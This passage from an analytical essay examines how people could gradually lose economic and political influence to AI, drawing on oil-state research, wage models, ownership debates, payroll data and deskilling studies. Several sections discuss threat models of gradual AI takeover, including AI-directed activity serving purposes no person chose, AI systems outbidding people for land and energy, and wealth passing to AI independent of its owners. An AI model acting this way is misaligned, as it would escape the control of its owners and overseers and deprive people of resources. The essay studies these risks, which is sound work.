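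### What oil states show

The closest thing to a test of claim 3 comes from *rentier states*, which get more of their income from a natural resource, usually oil, than from taxes. If governments serve people because they need tax revenue, governments with oil should serve them less. Many studies have found that autocracies with more oil are less likely to become democracies, a pattern political scientists call the resource curse.

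Haber and Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states might be autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, such as their history or their neighbours. Haber and Menaldo therefore used statistical models and data from 1800 to 2006 to track how democratic each country was as its resource income changed, which removes the influence of lasting differences between countries. They found no general tendency for resources to hold back democracy. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied heavily on resources had either benefited or been unaffected.

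Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and split it at about 1980. Before the 1970s, a handful of Western companies took most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil production did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers and five times the rate of the largest ones. Andersen and Ross also found a flaw in the count of 53 countries. Most of them had become more democratic, but countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy in the same period.

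Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument. The theory concerns money that reaches the government, so years in which foreign companies took the profits don't count against it. Their result also holds whichever year from 1982 to 1990 they use as the break. Still, it depends on about three decades in which military or communist rule ended in much of Latin America and eastern Europe, so some of the gap may reflect those transitions rather than the effect of oil elsewhere.

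Even if the resource curse is real, the finding is about autocracies that stay autocratic, whereas the worry about AI is that working democracies will decay. The oil evidence on democracies is more comforting. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg 2011) gives Norway and Botswana as examples of resource-rich economies that succeeded where others failed. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil, and it kept serving its people after the money arrived.

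In another respect, the danger from AI is greater than in oil states, because AI could also replace the workers those states still need. Norway needs nurses, soldiers and tax officials, and even the harshest oil monarchy needs guards. The nationalisations also suggest that the effect of AI would depend on who collects the profits. A country whose AI services all came from foreign companies would not become a rentier state, because its government would still have to tax its own people, however little they earned.

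### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) base their theory in *The Intelligence Curse* on the comparison with oil. They argue that states and large companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes and profits, and because people can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that can do nearly all work would remove the first reason and weaken the second. The intelligence curse is the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people.

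Drago and Laine's clearest example is schools. They argue that parents' desire for a human being in the classroom, which people often cite as the reason teachers' jobs are safe, won't protect those jobs if nobody who controls the money has a reason to pay for schools. They expect the curse from AI to be worse than the one from oil, because oil runs out and rulers know they will eventually need another source of income, whereas AI keeps improving.

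They also write that the curse is taking hold when the budgets of ordinary countries start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia, where oil supplies about 30% and 75% of state revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the revenue of the average OECD country. This warning sign is a useful measure of how much a government depends on its people, but a poor measure of how well it treats them, since Norway would meet it despite treating its people well.

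Drago and Laine acknowledge that oil states differ, citing a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers spend money on the population when they fear an uprising and keep it when they feel safe. If they are right, Oman's example offers little reassurance, because AI surveillance and automated police could make every ruler feel as safe as Equatorial Guinea's.

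Drago and Laine attribute the improvement in people's lives to moral change since the Enlightenment, growing wealth, and the incentives of states. AI would remove the incentives but increase the wealth. A country that spends a fifth of its output on pensions, health and schools could provide the same services for 2% of its output if output grew tenfold and the prices of those services didn't change. Fairly weak moral habits might be enough to sustain that spending. Drago and Laine argue that a state that taxed its AI companies to support its people would fall behind one that didn't. The disadvantage would be small at 2% of output, but much larger if land and energy became expensive, which depends more on the economy than on the state.

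Drago and Laine think people could avoid the curse by building AI that makes workers more useful, spreading control of it widely and strengthening democratic institutions. Their scenario also differs from that of Kulveit and colleagues because the powerful actors are probably people, at least for a while. It therefore describes a concentration of power that might later turn into an AI takeover.

### Pensioners, children and disabled people

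Rich countries already spend a great deal on people who do no paid work. Their hospitals replace the hips of 90-year-olds, for example, which suggests that institutions don't serve only the people they need.

Public support for children is the easiest to explain, since most of them will work and pay taxes one day. Pensioners vote, and workers accept paying for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Drago and Laine's theory allows for support for pensioners, because votes are one of the two reasons they give for serving people. Support for people whose disabilities prevent them from ever working is harder to explain. They are a minority, they can't strike, and a government that cut their support would probably save money. Their relatives vote, and anyone can imagine becoming disabled, but much of their support seems to come from a belief that abandoning them would be wrong.

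The simple version of the premise is therefore false. A more careful version is that people without leverage do well when they live among people who have it and care about them. For example, a disabled man may have a sister who is a nurse, and she votes, pays taxes and could go on strike. Today's welfare states don't disprove this, because a large part of the population still works in all of them. In a fully automated economy, nobody would have that kind of leverage, either themselves or through their relatives.

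But those pensioners would still have votes. Mowshowitz doubts that representation depends on paying taxes, and mentions Mitt Romney's remark in the 2012 US presidential campaign about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax. Those Americans kept the vote, but they also had other people to carry out the result of an election, including clerks who counted honestly and officers who would not have obeyed a president who had lost. If AI systems did those jobs and reliably followed the law, elections might stay binding for good, but if they obeyed whoever gave the orders, elections would be binding only as long as that person chose to respect the results.

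Slavery is a problem for the premise that being needed protects people, which Duvenaud put to Wiblin as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved people and treated them atrociously, because they could force them to work. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about modern dictatorships, which depend on their subjects and oppress them anyway. Being useful protects people only if they can also refuse, leave or fight back. Implicit alignment is therefore a weaker protection than its name suggests, and courts, unions and elections deserve more of the credit for decent government. The worry about AI remains, because a union has very little to bargain with if AI can replace its members overnight.

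### When one institution tries to rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can worsen one another's harms as well as keep one another in check, which they call mutual reinforcement. The state can tax companies that stop paying people, and a free press can expose a state that becomes abusive. But companies can also use their profits to influence the state and culture, as tobacco companies did for decades with legislation and public attitudes to smoking. A company that gained from replacing workers could likewise spend some of the gain on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that made replacement seem normal, and then earn more as a result.

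Rescue attempts can also go wrong through *burden-shifting*, in which one institution takes over a problem from another and becomes a more dangerous point of failure. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone a basic income out of taxes on AI companies. This gives people money again, but they now depend on the government for income while it no longer depends on them for taxes, so the state gains leverage over them and they lose leverage over it. If the state later stopped serving them, they would have no wages to fall back on. Other remedies can create similar risks. To protect people from manipulative AI content, a state must have the power to decide what they may see. Giving voters more direct control makes the state more vulnerable if AI has already shaped what voters want.

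Duvenaud adds that a basic income could set people against one another. When people earn their own living, one person's success rarely makes another worse off. When everyone lives on a share of a fixed government budget, each group gains by arguing that others deserve less. Duvenaud concedes that people could instead join forces to demand a larger budget, and says his argument is not a "slam-dunk". Pensioners already live on government payments, yet many governments are afraid of them. Depending on the state is dangerous mainly when people have no other way to influence it. People who owned shares in the AI companies would at least not depend on a yearly decision by parliament.

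### Why the loops might run downward

Feedback between institutions speeds up change, but that change can also work in people's favour. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education. After about two generations, educated citizens helped turn both countries into democracies.

Whether people regain influence or keep losing it could depend on how much they start with. As an invented example, suppose people have 80 points of influence out of 100. Automation takes away 3 points a year, and people use their remaining influence to win back 5% of their current total. At 80 points they win back 4, for a net gain of 1. At 50 they win back only 2.5, so their influence shrinks every year. The dividing line is 60, and societies starting on either side of it would move in opposite directions under the same pressure from automation.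 Nobody knows the real values, or whether influence behaves anything like this.

The argument for a downward direction is that the pressure to replace people comes from many sources and doesn't need to be organised. A company automates to cut costs, a government to keep up with its rivals, and a lonely person talks to an AI companion because it is patient. Resisting that pressure does take organisation, and anyone who resists alone ends up worse off. South Korea's upward loop also depended on the need for skilled workers, which AI would remove.

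This is a reasonable argument about the long run, but it does not show that the pressure must be stronger than the response. Restrictions that apply to every firm in a country do not put any of them at a disadvantage against domestic rivals, and governments have agreed on burdensome limits before, such as those on nuclear testing. AI could also strengthen the response by helping people understand legislation, find allies and notice when officials mislead them. Duvenaud wants governments to use AI to improve forecasting, coordination and decision-making soon, while people still have enough influence to insist on this.

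## Who would earn, own and decide in an economy run by AI

Most people influence the economy by earning wages and spending them. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US output and payments to workers at about 60%, a share that had held fairly steady for over a century. For example, a café opens near an office because the workers there can pay for coffee. If AI did their work, the money for their wages would go to the AI's owners. Economists call this income a return on capital, which includes data centres, robots, land and company shares.

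This shift would change what the economy produces even if total income kept rising. A billionaire spends less on everyday goods such as coffee than 10,000 office workers do, and reinvests much of the money left over. More of the economy would then make chips and power stations, and less of it would make things for ordinary households. People would still control the economy's direction as long as the owners chose the investments. They would lose that control too if AI systems made the choices and the owners could no longer change them.

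### How wages could rise and then collapse

Wages will not necessarily fall steadily as machines improve. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform every task people can. The model divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level, only people can do the rest, and the level rises each year. The economy needs every kind of task done, so a shortage of one limits what the others can produce.

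Automation pushes wages in two directions. When machines do some tasks cheaply, the remaining human tasks limit how much can be produced, so the people who do them earn more. But people who have lost their old tasks compete for the remaining ones, which lowers wages. The first effect is stronger early on, and the second is stronger later.

The turning point depends on how much capital there is. Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, and K/L the amount of capital per worker. Workers are scarce and well paid as long as K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). Below that point, there are more workers than the human-only tasks need, so some must do the same tasks as machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine's owner earns for the same work. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per worker. If capital stayed at that level, wages would fall this far when machines could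 do about 82% of tasks, while almost a fifth still needed people.

Investment postpones this, so the outcome depends on whether capital grows faster than automation spreads. In a simulation where machines take over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last tasks are automated. They end at a little over a third of their starting level, while the economy grows by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. If a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks for people, wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year. If automation continues at its historical pace, output and wages both keep growing at roughly 2% a year.

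The 5 and 20 years are assumptions that Korinek and Suh took from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton about when AGI might arrive. Their more useful result is that workers can do well for several years before a collapse.

### Wages without a share

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens after such a transition. The economy can't keep growing without more *bottleneck* work, such as energy and logistics, but it can grow without more *supplementary* work, such as live performance. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, because a fixed number of people would otherwise limit growth. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but nobody will pay them more than it would cost to have AI do it. If AI could do an hour of someone's work with $20 of computing, that person could earn at most $20 for the hour.

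When all work is a bottleneck, output is proportional to Q + H, where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power it would take to replace all human work. Workers' share of income is H/(Q + H), so they earn half of all income when Q equals H, 9% when Q is ten times H, and 1% when Q is a hundred times H. Their wages don't have to fall for their share to shrink.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so the wider economy would have to pay them at least that much. Korinek and Suh reach a different result because they start from a different economy. Their workers begin with plenty of machinery, which makes labour scarce and valuable. After the collapse, they earn exactly what they would have earned with no machinery. Restrepo compares wages after AGI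 with those in an economy that has no computing power, where workers never had that advantage.

The guarantee is limited because people in an AI-free zone would still need land, fuel and tractors, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if these resources are scarce, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

Restrepo's title refers to workers no longer being needed, a loss that higher wages wouldn't make up for. If half of all workers stopped work today, the economy would collapse, but in the future Restrepo describes, it would barely change. A strike would then have no force, even if the strikers had been earning more than their grandparents did.

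However, neither paper shows income going to anything other than people. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household owns all the capital, so it grows richer even as its wages collapse. In both models, owners gain relative to workers. A gradual AI takeover also requires a large part of the economy to stop serving any person.

### Richer every year, with a smaller say

In an example with invented numbers, people's spending starts at 95 units a year and grows by 3% annually. Activity that AI systems direct for purposes no person chose starts at 5 units and grows by 30%.

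| Year | People's spending | AI-directed activity | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 128 | 69 | 65% |
| 20 | 172 | 950 | 15% |

In this example of relative disempowerment, people spend 81% more after 20 years than at the start, but their share of economic activity falls from 95% to about 15%. AI-directed activity overtakes human spending in the thirteenth year, without any event that would alarm people.

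The result depends on the gap between the growth rates. If AI-directed activity grew by 10% a year, people would still have 84% after 20 years. The result also depends on what counts as AI-directed. A data centre that a company builds to earn profits for its shareholders doesn't count, because people chose to build it and will collect the money. Today's heavy spending on AI is therefore not evidence that AI-directed activity is growing.

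### When land and energy run short

People could still live comfortably on a small share of a rich economy, unless they have to compete for things that nobody can make more of. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose the economy in the table has 100 units of land, people need 40 of them for food and housing, and AI-directed companies spend a tenth of their budget on land. At first people can easily outbid the companies. By year 20 they must spend 37% of their income to get 40 units. In year 25 their entire income isn't enough, even though they are richer than ever in money terms, so their disempowerment is now absolute as well as relative.

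Korinek and Suh find a similar effect on wages. When they add to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns a tenth of all income, even automation at its historical pace eventually hurts workers. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

People could avoid this in several ways. If they owned the land, companies would have to pay them for it, and rising prices would make the owners rich, though not their tenants. A government could reserve land for farms and homes. New power stations could keep energy cheap, and people need little energy compared with what a fast-growing economy would produce. Food is harder to protect this way if farms and solar panels compete for the same fields.

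The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that material want is not the main danger. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, that wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift was worth $500,000 for every person on Earth. In an economy that doubled every few months, this would take a few years. But the calculation assumes that the prices of what people need haven't soared, so it is a good answer to fears about a shortage of manufactured goods but not of land.

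### If people own the machines

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the income has to go to somebody. Human wages may disappear, but people still own the companies and the data centres. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is a return on capital, and people receive it. If AI systems do earn wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because people can make more of them cheaply. A government could also tax AI wages at more than 50%.

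Davidson sees no competitive pressure to let AI systems own property either. An owner can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible and never check on it. That system will compete just as well as one that keeps the profits for itself.

Davidson concedes that a small fraction of people would own most of the capital. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a reason this concentration might last. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same rate of return, so each person's share of total wealth stays about where it was when human work lost its value. Someone who had no savings at that point can't build wealth by working.

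*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren Millidge, 2024) gives the most detailed reply, arguing that owners tend to lose out when an economy changes quickly. It compares people living off AI with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed enormous investment, yet the aristocrats lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Most of the growth was in new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and often in new firms that paid for their expansion out of their own profits, so landowners couldn't just buy a share of every new business. Index funds, which hold shares in many listed companies, have the same weakness today because they miss most start-ups.

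Existing owners' share would shrink over time even if they captured nearly all the value in each round of growth. If they captured 99%, their share would halve after 69 rounds, and at 90% it would halve after seven. Millidge thinks they would really capture less than 50%, probably, and that faster growth would make the rounds shorter.

But the money the aristocracy lost went to other people, who had their own ambitions and a legal right to keep what they earned. In the comments on a later copy of the essay, one reader argues that people with well-aligned AI would be in a much better position, like aristocrats with a whole class of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. For wealth to pass to AI systems, the systems would have to be able to keep it. Millidge admits that there is little direct economic incentive to build AI that is independent of its owners, and expects it to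 arise by mistake, through hostile people or from a slow growth in autonomy. Davidson has the better argument about who would receive the income.

Davidson's case is weaker on control. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone who owns a small share in each of 500 companies has little reason to study any of them. Millidge expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems working faster than people can follow, in industries that didn't exist a year earlier. Replying to Davidson, Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a large say in what its predecessors collected and could spend the money. The tax authority still carries the king's title, but he no longer decides what it collects or how the money is spent. Another commenter objects that kings lost this power through rebellions,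 an execution and the fear of more. The example shows that ownership in name can outlast control, but it gives little support to the idea that control is lost without conflict.

Kulveit also warns that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Davidson replies that this is already true. But a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while someone who lives entirely off shares would have nothing left if they lost them.

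Many people can't buy the most promising shares. A commenter answering for Kulveit pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, notes that an American's workplace pension can't invest directly in xAI, but the sultan of Oman can. Such barriers make some people richer than others without giving AI systems anything. They are therefore a reason to expect a concentration of power, which Davidson already considers the more likely outcome.

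### Taxes and shared ownership

Governments now raise much of their revenue by taxing work, and this revenue shrinks as wages fall. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP: (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 1, the limit falls from about 38% of GDP when capital earns 40% of income to about 9% when it earns 90%.

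Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes and that many providers charge for. With a 10% tax, an AI company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The money would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so countries without AI companies would also benefit. Cloud companies would check the token counts, since they run the models and already record how much computing their clients use. If a count couldn't be verified from outside, the tax would be based on typical usage, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system. How to tax models that people run on their own computers remains unsolved.

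The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. This exemption avoids discouraging investment, but it also covers automated companies that trade only with one another, as in Critch's production web. In year 20 of the example above, a 10% tax on everything people bought would raise about 17 units from an economy of 1,122, or 1.5%, and people would bear much of the cost. Irwin and colleagues intend the tax for an earlier stage, when workers' share of income has fallen but people are still the main consumers. It could pay for schools and pensions then, but it would do little to stop AI-directed activity from outgrowing human spending.

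Trammell argues that if the wealthy can pass on their fortunes undisturbed, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The tax would have to be global because owners could otherwise move their capital to countries that didn't tax it, but governments have little experience cooperating on that scale.

Another approach is to give people the capital. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. In Davidson's version, the government taxes AI, gives everyone a sum of money and requires them to invest it. They may spend only the returns. This would avoid part of the burden-shifting problem with a basic income. Shared ownership would also keep demand spread across many people instead of a few.

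Owning shares would not, by itself, give people control of the companies. Millions of small shareholders would have the same difficulty overseeing managers as today's index investors, and the managers' decisions would be harder to follow. Shareholders would need voting rights, AI advisers that worked for them, and a state that still had reasons to protect their property.

Governments could also slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year simulation, doing so from year 14 onward would keep wages growing exponentially, but the economy would eventually forgo almost all of the output it could have had. Reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, could also support wages. Either policy would reduce output only slightly at first, so a government could use it to gain time to widen ownership, but a country that kept it up for decades would fall far behind one that didn't.

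### What payrolls show so far

The clearest signs of AI's effect on the labour market are among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Companies hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay did not adjust in the same way. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

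Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread displacement.

They also caution that their figures don't show that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed jobs had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) reject the AI explanation for an earlier version of these results. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes expensive borrowing a less convincing explanation.

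French data show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in the Banque de France study *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. The trade publication Le Monde Informatique gave the study's figure as 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. The French Treasury concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that research can't yet establish AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

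All of this evidence concerns the first step in the argument, whether AI replaces workers, and it is weak evidence even for that. Strong employment among older workers does not refute that step, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise until shortly before they collapse. Mass unemployment would not confirm the rest of the argument either, because the profits could still go to human shareholders who decided how to spend them. More direct evidence would be a growing share of land, electricity and investment going to companies that no person could redirect.

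## How dependence on AI becomes hard to reverse

People who still have votes and shares could, in principle, switch off AI systems they disliked. Whether they could do so without serious disruption depends on what else could do the work and how soon it could take over.

### What counts as dependence

People depend on an AI system to the extent that withdrawing it would harm them. The harm depends on what they lose each day without the system and how many days it takes to replace it. A doctor who loses an AI note-taker can type the notes the next morning, but the invented town would have needed four years to rebuild its offices. The harm also depends on how much notice people get, since a council that couldn't manage without its system tomorrow might manage well with ten years to prepare. It can also be emotional, as when someone loses an AI companion, but for institutions it is mostly practical.

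Depending on an AI system means being unable to stop using it, which is different from using it, relying on it or trusting it. A radiologist who runs AI on every scan uses it heavily. She relies on it if she accepts its findings without checking the scans herself, and trusts it if she believes the findings will be right. A hospital's radiologists could do all three without the hospital depending on the system, as long as they could still read the scans alone. The town's new majority, by contrast, wanted to stop using its system and couldn't. Figures on how many people use AI, or how much they trust it, are therefore poor measures of dependence.

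### From optional aid to legal requirement

Bridge inspection is a hypothetical example of how AI might become harder to stop using. At first, software looks for cracks in the inspectors' photographs, and inspectors consult it if they like. The agency could switch it off with almost no disruption. Then the agency runs it on every bridge and asks inspectors to explain in writing whenever they disagree with it. Agreeing is now less work than disagreeing, so inspectors look less carefully themselves. After a few years they are out of practice, and they would need months of supervised work before anyone should rely on their unaided judgement.

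Next, the agency closes its training scheme, because an apprentice takes five years to train and managers expect AI to do the whole job by then. Kulveit and colleagues call this *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which institutions spend less on human abilities because they expect AI to replace them. The expectation can help to fulfil itself, since without new inspectors the agency will have to keep using the software even if it turns out worse than the managers hoped.

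Engineers then stop designing bridges for human inspectors. New bridges have thousands of sensors inside them and no walkways underneath. Finally, the building code defines a safe bridge by sensor readings that only software can interpret, and insurers refuse to cover a bridge that doesn't meet the code. Returning to human inspection would take new inspectors, walkways and a new law. Each step saved money at the time, but the people who took it are mostly not the ones who would have to pay to reverse it.

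Economists and historians call this kind of process *path dependence*, in which earlier choices limit later ones because people have built on them. When going back becomes very hard or impossible, the result is called *lock-in*. The standard example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A country's first railway could use any of several widths. Once the country's locomotives, tunnels and platforms fit one width, switching to a slightly better one isn't worth the cost of rebuilding them.

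In a more recent case, power and water companies began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with many cyber threats ever since, according to *Load-Bearing*, a study of AI in American infrastructure (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026). A company that can control its pumps remotely no longer needs staff at every pumping station, so if it disconnected, it would have to staff them again. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project to help essential services that have little money for cybersecurity, considers telling these services to disconnect whatever they can't protect, but warns that "there may be no going back".

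### When the trained people run out

Suppose a country has 1,000 people who can inspect bridges without AI, just enough to do all the work. Each year 6% of them leave, nobody trains to replace them, and the amount of inspection needed grows by 4%. After *n* years, 1,000 × 0.94ⁿ inspectors remain, but doing all the work without AI would take 1,000 × 1.04ⁿ.

| Year | Inspectors remaining | Inspectors needed without AI | Share of the work they could cover |
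|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 5 | 734 | 1,217 | 60% |
| 10 | 539 | 1,480 | 36% |

The agency never dismisses anyone, and people leave at an ordinary rate. Yet after seven years the remaining inspectors could cover less than half the work.

Recovery is slow because the remaining inspectors must also train the new ones. If the agency changes its mind in year 10, and each remaining inspector takes on one apprentice for five years, the country will have about 934 inspectors in year 15, even if every apprentice finishes. The work will have grown further by then, and they could cover only 52% of it.

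The example is pessimistic because it assumes that nobody trains, but it also makes the optimistic assumption that the remaining inspectors are as good as ever. If lack of practice made them a fifth slower, they could cover 29% of the work in year 10 instead of 36%. Much of the work could also wait in an emergency. If only 30% of inspections were urgent, inspectors working at full speed could do all the urgent ones in year 10, but not in year 12.

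Whether anything like this is happening depends partly on whether firms are hiring, and therefore training, fewer beginners. The payroll records already described are consistent with that. It also depends on whether experts who use AI lose their skills and whether beginners who use it fail to acquire them.

### Do experts forget?

The most direct evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The researchers counted how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in procedures done without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before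 the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

If the software caused that drop, a few months of using it were enough to make experienced doctors noticeably worse at working without it. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, so a difference in season or patients might explain some of the drop. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

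A longer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of procedures in the first phase, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and fell back to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences such as patients' age, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group.

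The less experienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice between those phases, which could hide some loss of skill. The experienced doctors had less left to learn, so their steady results are better evidence against rapid deskilling. Still, each doctor performed only 69 to 312 procedures with the software, so the results don't show what happens to someone who uses it for ten years.

One small study even suggests that training with the software has a lasting benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with the software did better than those who had trained without it, though six doctors are too few to settle much. Overall, the colonoscopy studies make deskilling among experts a reasonable worry, but they don't establish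 that it happens.

### Do beginners learn?

Researchers can study beginners more rigorously by randomly assigning some of them to learn with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a Python library they hadn't used before. Half the programmers had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library.

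Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reported that participants who had used AI scored 50% on average, while the others scored 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent so long writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's better scores to the errors they had to find and fix by themselves. People also need to be good at finding errors to check an AI system's work.

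How participants used the assistant seemed to make a large difference to their scores. Those who handed over the coding or debugging averaged between 24% and 39%, depending on their approach, while those who asked for explanations or concentrated on concepts averaged between 65% and 86%. But participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may just have been more eager to learn.

Other trials, many of them collected in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), have had mixed results. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on mathematics practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A second version of the tutor, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127%, and the students who used it did about as well in the exam as those who had never had AI.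 In trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues found that AI help harmed later unaided performance, mainly among those who asked for solutions.

Contractor and Reyes, however, found that access to an assistant improved the unaided test scores of their 211 participants by 0.27 standard deviations, which would put an average person above about 61% of the comparison group. Most of the gain remained a week later. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic communication while AI commented on their attempts, and their skills improved by nearly one standard deviation. The most likely explanation for the whole pattern is that people learn when they do the difficult part themselves. Fan calls this explanation a strong candidate but not yet established, because no trial has controlled how much of the thinking people did.

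Fan also warns against drawing conclusions about the whole population. The trials are small and specific, while the large datasets on how people use AI assistants rarely record what anyone learned. One exception is a dataset of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students there spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores rose in unsupervised tests and fell in supervised ones. This is what we would expect if students were having AI do their practice problems, although other things in their lives also changed in the same period.

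These results matter more for the staffing example than the colonoscopy studies do, because an expert who is out of practice may recover within months, while someone who never learned the job would have to learn it from scratch. The trials also suggest that this failure to learn is avoidable, since the same model can help or harm learning depending on how its developers set it up.

### Infrastructure built for AI

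Companies are already putting AI in charge of equipment. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* describes how companies, under pressure from boards and investors to raise productivity, are starting to use AI to make decisions in battery farms, solar farms, wind farms and mines. Dragos sells security for industrial systems, so it benefits if the subject seems urgent. But Pendleton and colleagues also write that AI is becoming essential to running the American power grid. They expect it to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong. They want safeguards now, before reversing course becomes too expensive.

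Infrastructure also creates a circular dependence, because AI itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications. If grid operators needed AI to restore power, a long blackout that shut down the AI's data centres could leave them unable to restart the grid. Backup generators would help only until their fuel ran out.

AI is also likely to be least dependable in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that systems designed for statistically familiar uncertainty struggle when failures cascade in ways their training didn't cover. People would then have to take over the hardest cases with little recent practice.

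*Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) explains why companies might rebuild a power grid so that people can no longer run it, though none of the evidence above shows that they have. An AI agent that succeeds in 80% of attempts will succeed four times in a row only 41% of the time. Skorburg thinks this unreliability makes a sudden takeover unlikely for now, since AI systems would have to carry out a long plan without failing. But it also gives businesses a reason to remove whatever confuses the systems. Skorburg fears "re-building, not a rebellion", and expects most routes to reliable AI to involve reorganising human work around what AI can do.

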